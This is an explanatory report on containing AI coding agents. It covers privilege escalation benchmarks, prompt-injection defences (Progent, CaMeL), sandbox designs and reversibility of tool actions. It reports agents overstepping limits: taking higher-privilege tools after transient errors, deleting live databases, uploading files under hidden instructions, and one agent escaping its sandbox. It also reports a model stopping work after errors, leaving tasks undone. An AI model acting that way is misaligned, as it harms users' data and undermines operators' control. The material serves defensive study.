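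The restriction also had to be in the token or at Railway, because the agent sent its command through a shell, and a harness that checked only tool names could not have distinguished the command from ordinary shell use. Abdelwahab now recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent with permission to change a project can still damage it, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

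Published accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different moments. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. He had restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware quotes his 27 April post announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got all of it back. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* says the restoration took about an hour, while Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says the data returned two days later. Both can be true if the hour covers only the restoration.

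PocketOS could not have counted on this. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that the same command deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website. Railway has since extended it to commands like the one the agent sent.

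### Agents often choose more powerful tools than they need

Narrow permissions would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do in June 2026 with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. In each of its 544 scenarios, an agent receives a task and six simulated tools. Three are standard, and three have higher privileges, such as administrator access or the ability to skip a validation step. Two AI judges and a team of human reviewers checked that any of the six tools can complete the task alone.

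The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a brief service outage, but the second succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work the first time. The benchmark gives the agent five turns and counts a violation if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all three standard ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%. Only GLM-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to enrol a student who had met all the requirements. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error and a request to retry. Instead of retrying, the agent switched to an administrative tool that enrolled the student without the usual checks.

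Temporary tool failures account for much of agents' use of tools with more privilege than a task needs. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for three small models on the same benchmark with no tool failures. Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios when the tools worked, but escalated early in 56.6% when the standard tools failed at first. A larger Qwen3 model went from 6.1% to 63.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no change. An operator who tests an agent only while its tools are working may therefore see little of the problem.

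Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop them from using more privileges than a task needs. One small model's violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and another's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues then trained models specifically to prefer lower privileges, first with 1,994 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded finishing with standard tools and penalised early escalation. This reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. The lowest rate was 18.9%, for a small Qwen3 model that reasons before it acts. The trained models kept at least about 96% of their original scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use.

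The training scenarios did not appear in the benchmark, but they followed the same pattern, in which the first call failed and the second succeeded. The models may partly have learned to expect this pattern, so the improvement could be smaller with real tools. Even after the improvement, the agent took unnecessary power in 18.9% of scenarios.

In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues tried an easier remedy. They added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. In other runs they instructed the agent to prefer the least privilege and retry failed tools, or combined the label with this instruction. The table gives the percentage of scenarios for six of their eight models. "Early" means the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the standard ones, and "safe" means it completed the task without using a higher-privilege tool.

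| Model | Early: no help | Early: labels | Early: labels and instruction | Safe: no help | Safe: labels | Safe: labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
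| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels alone reduced early escalation considerably, but on most models they mainly delayed it. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without labels or the instruction, it tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a higher-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three standard tools once before switching. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Control labels about response times did not reduce early escalation on any model, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

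Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated but completed only 19.9% of tasks without help. It usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but the user still has to finish the job. Newer models may do better on both counts. The researchers used the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels but did not test it as an agent.

Training, labels and instructions are forms of prevention, because the agent keeps the powerful tools and only becomes less likely to use them. In these scenarios, the operator could have removed the higher-privilege tools without making any task impossible.

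### When the task's needs are not known in advance

Removing tools looks easy in the benchmark because its designers knew which ones would suffice, which an operator often doesn't know. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a fixed purpose, so the phone can show the app's permissions at installation and analysts can compare them with its code. An agent's purpose changes with each request.

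In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it needs different permissions. Clearing the agent's memory and starting again would be secure, but the agent would lose useful context. If it keeps its memory, malicious text from a page it has already read may influence the choice of new permissions.

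Even a clear task may not determine the right permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both omitted permissions a task needed and granted ones it didn't. Making the models stricter would reduce unneeded permissions but lead them to omit more of the needed ones. There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions that is enough for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* describes cases in Microsoft's system where either of two permissions is enough and neither includes the other. Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating, so the rating can't be used to choose between them.

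The main reply to this objection is to adjust permissions while the agent works. Progent (latest version May 2026) puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program checks every call against rules on tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

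Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow, and P′ the proposed new rules. Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new rules allow anything the old ones blocked, the change is an expansion and needs approval. A solver, which is a program that checks logical statements, determines whether they do.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model that writes the rules then proposes permissions to read emails, look up the account and post to Slack, which is an expansion. After the agent learns the account name, Progent automatically restricts posts to that account. One of the recent messages contains a hidden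 instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send email, that would be another expansion, which the approver can refuse.

On *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of rule changes expanded the agent's permissions, so a human approving those expansions would see few requests.

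In these tests, though, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depended partly on a language model writing sensible rules, and the guarantee against unapproved expansion gave no protection. If attacks succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. When people reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that everyday reviewers would be less careful. An operator who cannot rely on careful reviewers can reject all expansions, but the agent then cannot complete tasks that need new permissions.

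Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained the success rate on ordinary tasks or reduced it only marginally. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so each additional failure lowers the rate by about one percentage point, which makes it too small to measure a small drop precisely. Operators with unusual tasks will probably need to measure the effect on those tasks themselves. Progent also cannot stop harm that stays within the task's permissions, such as an attack that persuades a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product.

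CaMeL separates the agent's decisions from the data it reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model processes outside text but has no tools. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the security rules before every tool call. In the Slack example, text from a stranger's email could not add a new step to the plan.

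This gives strong protection, but papers differ on its drawbacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says that CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance, while Shi and colleagues write that it reduces usefulness and requires developers to change the agent's internal design. One reason for these drawbacks is that the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the system to several agents, reports that developers had to document the format of every tool's output to get reasonable performance. They need to do this only once for each set of tools. Requests such as "do what Alice's email says" are harder to support because the steps to follow are in the outside text.

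MiniScope works out which permissions include others, calculates a small set that covers the agent's plan, and asks the user to approve it. Operators don't have to write rules by hand, but MiniScope has to choose between sets when no single one is smallest, and the user may approve the result without reading it.

An agent whose forbidden calls are blocked can still fail at permitted ones. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents respect the access rules of a fictional consultancy, supports enforcing any denial that a program can check. But it also found that models fail at requests they are authorised to carry out, which only better training can fix. Operators who measure how much restrictions reduce an agent's performance should therefore run the same tasks without them, or they may blame the restrictions for failures that would have happened anyway.

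For tasks that recur, an operator can find unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that removes the permissions requested in a coding agent's project files one at a time, rerunning the task after each removal. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. The shop could do the same with a month of old complaints on a copy of its system, although a rare complaint outside that sample might need a removed permission.

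### Permissions that combine across several agents

Two agents can each have reasonable permissions and still be dangerous together. Suppose one of the shop's agents can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the company, while another writes newsletters and has no access to the records. If the first can send notes to the second, customers' private details could end up in a newsletter. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would not reveal the problem. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also be able to approve another agent's access, which *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) calls gatekeeping.

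Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The operator first arranges the company's systems as a tree, with the whole company at the top and departments, teams and individual resources below. For two actions on different resources, let D be the depth at which their branches meet, counting the top as zero. Their distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where F lies between 1 and 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. If the branches meet only at the top, d is between 0.5 and 1. If they meet one level down, within a department, d is between 0.125 and 0.25.

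The operator then draws a link between two agents if they can communicate and their permissions include actions at least a chosen distance apart. Agents can also influence each other through shared storage, when one can write something the other reads, and the method then compares what the first can write with what the second can read. With a minimum distance of 0.3, it would link the shop's two agents if the records and the newsletter system belonged to different departments, but not if they belonged to the same one. An agent's effective reach includes the permissions of every agent it can influence through these links, directly or through other agents.

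The method is a cautious screening tool because it links agents that could combine their permissions, even if they never would. Parisel demonstrates it on an illustrative company rather than on real incidents, so it isn't yet clear how many false alarms it would raise. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement. In the shop's case, a threshold of 0.3 would miss a leak between two agents in the same department, which could harm customers just as much.

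Several agents can also share one set of enforced rules. Shi and colleagues applied Progent to a coordinator with six specialised sub-agents for email, banking, travel and other work. They treated the whole group as one agent because it served one user. The rules blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without them. Separate rules for each sub-agent make more sense when different people operate the sub-agents or when the sub-agents' permissions differ widely.

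Neither arrangement fully controls the combined effect of many permitted actions. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and list limits on such accumulation among the main unsolved problems. An agent that may look up one customer's address at a time can still collect all 40,000, and several agents can divide the work. The shop can put a shared daily cap on lookups, as it did for refunds. When it lists the worst losses, it should treat agents that exchange data as a single agent with all their permissions.

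## Enclosing the system in a sandbox

Limits on individual tools do little once an agent has a shell, because a shell can run almost any program on the computer. A sandbox restricts the shell as well, because it is an enclosed computing environment whose boundary determines which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Once the operator has set the boundary, nobody has to judge each command that stays inside it.

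### What a sandbox enforces

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, a rule on the harness's own file tools failed because it did not cover the shell. Many harnesses therefore also check the text of shell commands, but these filters failed in 52 reports. Different commands can have the same effect, so a filter that blocks the usual delete command may still allow a script that deletes the same files.

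A sandbox restricts what a model's commands can do. OpenAI engineer Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits them. If one of these programs tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the change, whatever the model expected the command to do. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation that this boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run".

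Claude Code's sandbox also blocks commands from connecting directly to the network. They have to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against an approved list. The sandbox also restricts processes so that a command can't get an unrestricted program to act for it. On a Mac, for instance, a sandboxed command can't launch or control other applications unless the user changes a setting.

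The network and file restrictions depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, an agent misled by an attacker could send out any keys it can read. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

The restrictions also have to work on programs that aren't written to follow them. In OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows, the harness changed settings so that common developer tools could not connect to the internet. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", because even a non-malicious program could ignore the settings and connect anyway. OpenAI's engineers replaced it with a firewall rule for a separate user account, which blocks outgoing connections from every program running under that account. The new version needs an administrator's permission to install, which the engineers had hoped to avoid.

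A sandbox might have prevented both large deletions described earlier. Without network access, the PocketOS agent could not have sent its command to Railway. In the September incident, the operating system could have protected the live files if the sandbox had let the agent write only to the copies and had checked each file's real location. But that incident involved Windows folders, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run directly on Windows, so the developer would first have had to set up a Linux environment, a container or a virtual machine.

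### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers described a different sandbox for each of three products. The table shows the drawbacks of each design and what it puts at risk, assuming the boundary holds.

| Design | Worst damage | What the user must understand | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable container on Anthropic's servers (claude.ai) | Files in the current session | Nothing about commands | Anything that needs the user's own files or a lasting workspace |
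| Operating-system sandbox on the developer's machine (Claude Code) | The project folder | Shell commands, when Claude asks for an exception | Commands that need the network or other folders, unless the user approves them |
| Virtual machine with chosen folders (Claude Cowork) | The chosen folders, and any services the user connects | Which folders to share | Start-up time, and tasks that need other files or programs on the computer |

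For each session, claude.ai uses a new container, an isolated environment with its own files. The engineers had to protect Anthropic's systems and protect customers from one another, so most of their work before launch was ordinary server and network security.

Claude Code needs access to the developer's files, tools and network to be of much use. Its sandbox lets commands read files and write inside the project, but denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that permission prompts within the company fell by 84% after it introduced this design. Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but Anthropic gives no matching figure for harm.

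The coding company Cursor found a smaller reduction. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies measured different things in different products, so these figures do not show which sandbox is better.

Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions, and a tired user can approve an exception without reading it. Anthropic considers this acceptable for developers, who can usually understand a shell command if they look at it.

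Most users of Claude Cowork, which does general office work, probably cannot. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folders to share with the virtual machine, and code inside it cannot access the rest of the computer or the passwords stored there. For each folder, the user can allow read-only access, full access, or reading and writing but not deleting.

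In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside, so Claude can still respond and help with the fault, while the code the agent executes still runs inside. Anthropic judges that this change had minimal impact on security. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Users and administrators now have to decide whether to trust each server, as they would with any other software they install.

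The designs also differ in how hard they are to break out of. In an operating-system sandbox, the agent's commands share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let them escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. According to *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), ordinary containers isolate code less well than small virtual machines do. Seatbelt, the mechanism Claude Code uses on Macs, is harder to compare because commands run under it share the kernel, but Seatbelt also enforces its rules there.

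### Defaults in current coding agents

The protection users get by default varies widely between products. The table compares four current ones, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub. For Claude Code on the user's computer, the table lists the restrictions that apply once the user turns on the sandbox.

| Agent | Sandbox | Network | Where it can write | Separate branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
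| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Off by default | No destination until someone or something approves it | Project and a temporary folder | User's choice |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | Always | A standard list of approved destinations | Its own virtual machine | It can push only to the configured branch |
| Codex, on the user's computer | On by default | Off | Project and temporary folders, except the project's history | Recommended |
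| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Always | GitHub, plus a standard list of software sources | A temporary environment and one branch | Required, and a person must merge it |

Claude Code's local sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. An operator who wants to keep a key secret therefore has to block access to it or store it elsewhere. Otherwise, only the network restrictions would prevent a leak.

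In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a setup phase runs first, with network access and any secrets it needs to install software. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work. The agent can use the installed software but cannot leak the secrets.

Other products range from strict defaults to no sandbox. Zed, a code editor, now blocks its agent's terminal by default from accessing the network or writing outside the project. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that, as of July 2026, Codex had the most serious investment in sandboxing. Two of the largest agents, Hermes and OpenCode, had no operating-system sandbox of their own, though Hermes can run its commands in separate environments.

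### Separate branches and working copies

Developers can also separate an agent's work from everyone else's within a project. Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, lets them keep several parallel versions, called branches. Changes on one branch do not affect the main version until someone merges them.

Copilot's cloud agent has the strictest arrangement of the four. GitHub allows it to push to only one branch, and it cannot approve or merge its own changes. The person who requested the work cannot give the required approval either. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent has no access to other repositories. By default, GitHub also holds back the project's automated workflows until someone with write access approves them. These workflows can test or release code, so without this restriction an unmerged branch might affect live systems.

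The branch limits damage because the main version stays intact however bad the agent's code is. The review before merging is a form of prevention, but the high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people may be more attentive when reviewing one finished change than when approving each command.

OpenAI recommends a separate branch for local work with Codex but does not require one. The sandbox does protect the folder that contains Git's history. In the September incident, that protection could have preserved the saved versions even if the agent had deleted every current file. But saving a new version writes to the same folder, so Codex has to leave the sandbox to do it.

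Developers who run several agents at once often give each its own working copy, known in Git as a worktree. OpenAI supports this in its Codex app. Worktrees keep the agents from overwriting one another's files, but all the worktrees share one history. Claude Code's sandbox allows an agent in a worktree to write to that shared history, but not to some settings and scripts. A worktree is only a separate folder, so without a sandbox, nothing stops the agent from writing outside it.

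### Why users switch sandboxes off

Building and testing software often takes more access than a user would expect. A test may need a database, and a build may download packages or write to a folder that several projects share. Zhong and colleagues found a poorly fitting sandbox in 41 of their 290 reports. Some sandboxes blocked builds, test suites or graphics processor use, while others left important files inside the sandbox exposed.

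When a sandboxed command fails, many harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues report that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. A user who only needed to run one test then loses the protection for every later command.

Enough programs are incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox that Anthropic's documentation has a long troubleshooting section. Docker, a program for running containers, does not work inside the sandbox. Most database programs cannot connect from inside it, even to an approved destination, because they do not use its proxy. Users can exclude a program from the sandbox, but it then runs with all of their access. Permitting one more folder or destination is much safer when that is enough to make the program work.

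Without a usable sandbox, the alternatives are poor. Before OpenAI built a Windows sandbox for Codex, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or let the agent run everything unrestricted.

Sandbox use appears to be fairly low. In an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Most respondents came from the researcher's professional, startup and university networks, so the figure is only a rough guide. Cursor reports that a third of requests on supported platforms run in its sandbox, which is also consistent with low use.

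Cursor's engineers noticed that their agent kept repeating blocked commands without asking for the access it needed, so they changed the error messages to name the restriction responsible and, in some cases, to suggest requesting more access. The agent then recovered from blocked commands much more often. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can request access to particular destinations for a single command. If the classifier approves the request, the access lasts only until the command ends.

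A company can also stop its employees from switching the sandbox off. OpenAI (2026) does this for its own use of Codex, through settings that users cannot override. Claude Code has similar settings for administrators. By default, it runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, and a user's standing approval of a command also covers retrying it outside the sandbox after a failure. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox and can turn off these retries, but should first arrange access for the tools that employees need, so that they can keep working.

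### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox may cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools or MCP servers. GitHub warns that the Copilot agent's firewall covers programs the agent starts through its shell but not MCP servers or the setup steps, and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole program inside a boundary, especially if the user has turned off permission prompts.

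Approving a network destination also allows everything the agent can do there. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so its network filter allowed it. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a shared file could make Claude upload other files from the same folder to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed these uploads, as designed, because it checked only the destination. Anthropic has since added a check that the request belongs to the user's session.

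PocketOS could have had the same problem. If its agent had needed Railway for legitimate work, the company would have approved Railway as a destination, and the sandbox would not have blocked the deletion. An operator should check what the agent can do at each approved destination and with whose credentials. GitHub's firewall allows somewhat finer control, because administrators can approve a single section of a site instead of all of it.

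Anthropic's engineers found that the parts they had built themselves were the weakest. The widely used software for isolating code held up in all three products, while the custom network filter in Cowork failed. Researchers also reported three flaws in Claude Code in which code ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. One company's experience is limited evidence, but the finding is plausible because established isolation software has faced years of attacks. But few operators can avoid custom parts. OpenAI's engineers considered three existing Windows mechanisms, found that none suited a coding agent, and built their own from standard components such as user accounts and the Windows firewall. In a design like this, the connections between components need the most testing. Widely used parts can fail too, and in 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox by exploiting a series of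 flaws.

Isolation can hide an agent's activity from security teams. Many companies install monitoring software on employees' computers to detect suspicious programs. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software could detect the virtual machine but not the activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. In the earlier formula for the maximum loss, the virtual machine reduces the damage one action can do but may increase t₁, the time until someone notices.

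OpenAI combines the two sources of information when it uses Codex internally. Its monitoring software reports unusual activity on a computer, and Codex's logs show what the user asked for, which tools the agent used and which requests the sandbox blocked. An AI system compares them and passes its analysis to the security team. Codex does not export these logs by default, so a company that wants to do the same has to enable the export.

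Finally, a sandbox does not protect what is inside it. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose extent Zhong and colleagues could determine, 42% caused harm outside the project folder. The harm in the other 58% stayed inside the folder, so a sandbox that allowed writing throughout the project could have worked perfectly without preventing it. These cases come from public reports and are not a representative sample. Some of the agents may also have already been in sandboxes, which would raise the share of damage inside the project.

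An operator can reduce this loss by sharing a smaller folder or making part of it read-only. Cowork's option to forbid deletion also helps, but an agent that can write to a file can still replace its contents with something useless. In the same reports, unwanted writing (44%) was slightly more common than deletion (39%). If the agent must change a valuable file, the operator needs a copy that the agent cannot reach.

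## Making actions reversible

A copy makes an action reversible only if someone can use it to undo the damage. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for truly undoing an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The person or program that acted must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

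Suppose the shop's agent mistakenly cuts the price of a kettle from $40 to $4. If the system keeps old prices and lets the agent edit prices, the agent can put the old price back. If the agent can read the old prices in a log but can't restore them, the system meets only the first condition. If a customer has already ordered a kettle for $4, the shop can correct the price but still has to deal with the order.

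### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, assuming each call does what the agent requested. Their draft registry, published in November 2026, applies the classes to 536 tools that agents can reach through MCP. The examples below are tools for Git and for a small database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
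| R0, no effect | Nothing | Viewing the changes selected for the next saved version in Git | 333 | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state | Saving a new version in Git | 31 | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave a small internal table behind | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
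| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the selection of changes in Git, since the agent may be unable to reconstruct it | 39 | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Updating a database through a tool that makes each change permanent at once | 115 | Never act alone |

The 115 irreversible tools make up 21% of the registry, but 57% of the 203 tools that change anything. These are draft labels for the tools on 20 servers, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. The definitions are also strict, so a tool that sends content to outsiders belongs in R4 even if the sender can later delete the message.

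An action's class can also depend on how the operator prepares. A database update may become restorable if the operator first saves the old values and can write them back, but saving a copy cannot change the class of a disclosure.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi agreed with the registry on 75 tools, rated 67 as less reversible and rated six as more reversible. Sufi agreed on 30 of the 34 tools that the registry called irreversible, but on only one of the 31 that it called restorable. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery.

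This check was not independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The 51% match rate also doesn't measure accuracy, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where agreement was lowest. Even so, operators should be more suspicious when a tool is labeled reversible than when it is labeled irreversible.

A single label can also cover cases with very different outcomes. The registry puts closing a browser tab in R3. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

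MCP lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, but these marks cannot show that compensation is possible. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the marks into their classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, relying on the marks would have let calls through where the registry requires approval.

The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests. In 1,209 recorded agent runs without attacks, a guard based on the classes would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every write. An operator who wants fewer requests therefore has to make more actions restorable. The guard was better at catching attacks, however. It flagged the harmful action in all 29 attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, while the simple rule flagged 18. The guard caught the other 11 because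 it treats fetching a web page as a possible way to send data out.

### Saving and restoring earlier states

The simplest method is a snapshot, a copy of the state at one moment. The harness copies the file, confirms that the copy exists and only then lets the agent edit the original. If the edit turns out to be wrong, the harness restores the file from the copy. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the harness blocked the edit whenever it could not save a copy first.

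Developers often rely on Git to undo changes, but it covers less than they may expect. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files in one project and skips any the user has told it to ignore, which often include sensitive or very large files. An agent with write access can damage the Git history along with the files, as happened in the September incident.

Restoring a snapshot can also erase someone else's work. Suppose an agent damages the first paragraph of a document at 10:00 and a colleague improves the second at 10:30. If the operator restores the 9:00 copy, both the damage and the colleague's improvement are lost.

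Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with four versions of a text file, which differed in their characters and line endings. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A program that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work but also the agent's error. A three-way merge compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

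The same problem occurred in databases. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery. In Git, a contributor saved a version after the agent did, and a command meant to undo the agent's version instead removed the contributor's from the history, though the contributor's file stayed on disk. A recovery test should therefore include a later change by someone else and check that it survives.

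Databases offer a more precise way to undo changes. A program can group several changes into a transaction, then either commit them permanently or roll them all back. Many databases also write every change to a transaction log. With last night's backup and the log, an administrator can often rebuild the database as it stood a minute before the error. The administrator then has to reapply any legitimate changes made after that point.

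A tool can make rollback useless by committing too early. The database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed each update before returning a result, so by the time the agent received the result, no transaction was left to roll back. They could still reverse the update by saving the old values beforehand. Their reversal restored those values only if the row hadn't changed again, so it didn't overwrite later updates.

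Delayed deletion needs less preparation. The system hides an item immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period, such as the 48 hours that Railway now also applies to deletions requested by programs. If someone notices the error within that period, the operator can still recover the item. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or destroy hidden items early. Delayed deletion doesn't help with overwritten files unless the system keeps their old versions.

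### Two deleted databases

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is a first-hand account of the deletion by DataTalks.Club's owner.

Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the setup that already ran the course platform, although Claude had advised keeping them separate. The state file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates.

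Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude to delete the duplicates and copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then ran Terraform's command for destroying everything listed in the file. Grigorev knew the command was coming but thought it would remove only the duplicates.

The automatic snapshots were deleted with the database. AWS found another copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. The deletion met the first condition for restoration, since a record of the earlier state existed, but failed the second because Grigorev had no way to write it back. The registry would class this as an R3 recovery, which Grigorev's own backups did not guarantee.

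Grigorev has since added protection against deletion and backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This is much better evidence that the data can be recovered than a message that the backup succeeded, because it tests the restoration itself. A query that only counts rows could still miss damaged contents.

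In July 2026, a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the live database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent used a tool named Prisma to compare two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, Prisma empties and rebuilds a disposable "shadow" database. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. In a Reddit post quoted in the incident report, the developer said this happened within ten minutes of first trying Claude Code.

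The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The Russian security news site SecurityLab (2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data and other sources held more. Prisma had begun to rebuild the structure from outdated instructions that lacked the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables vanished.

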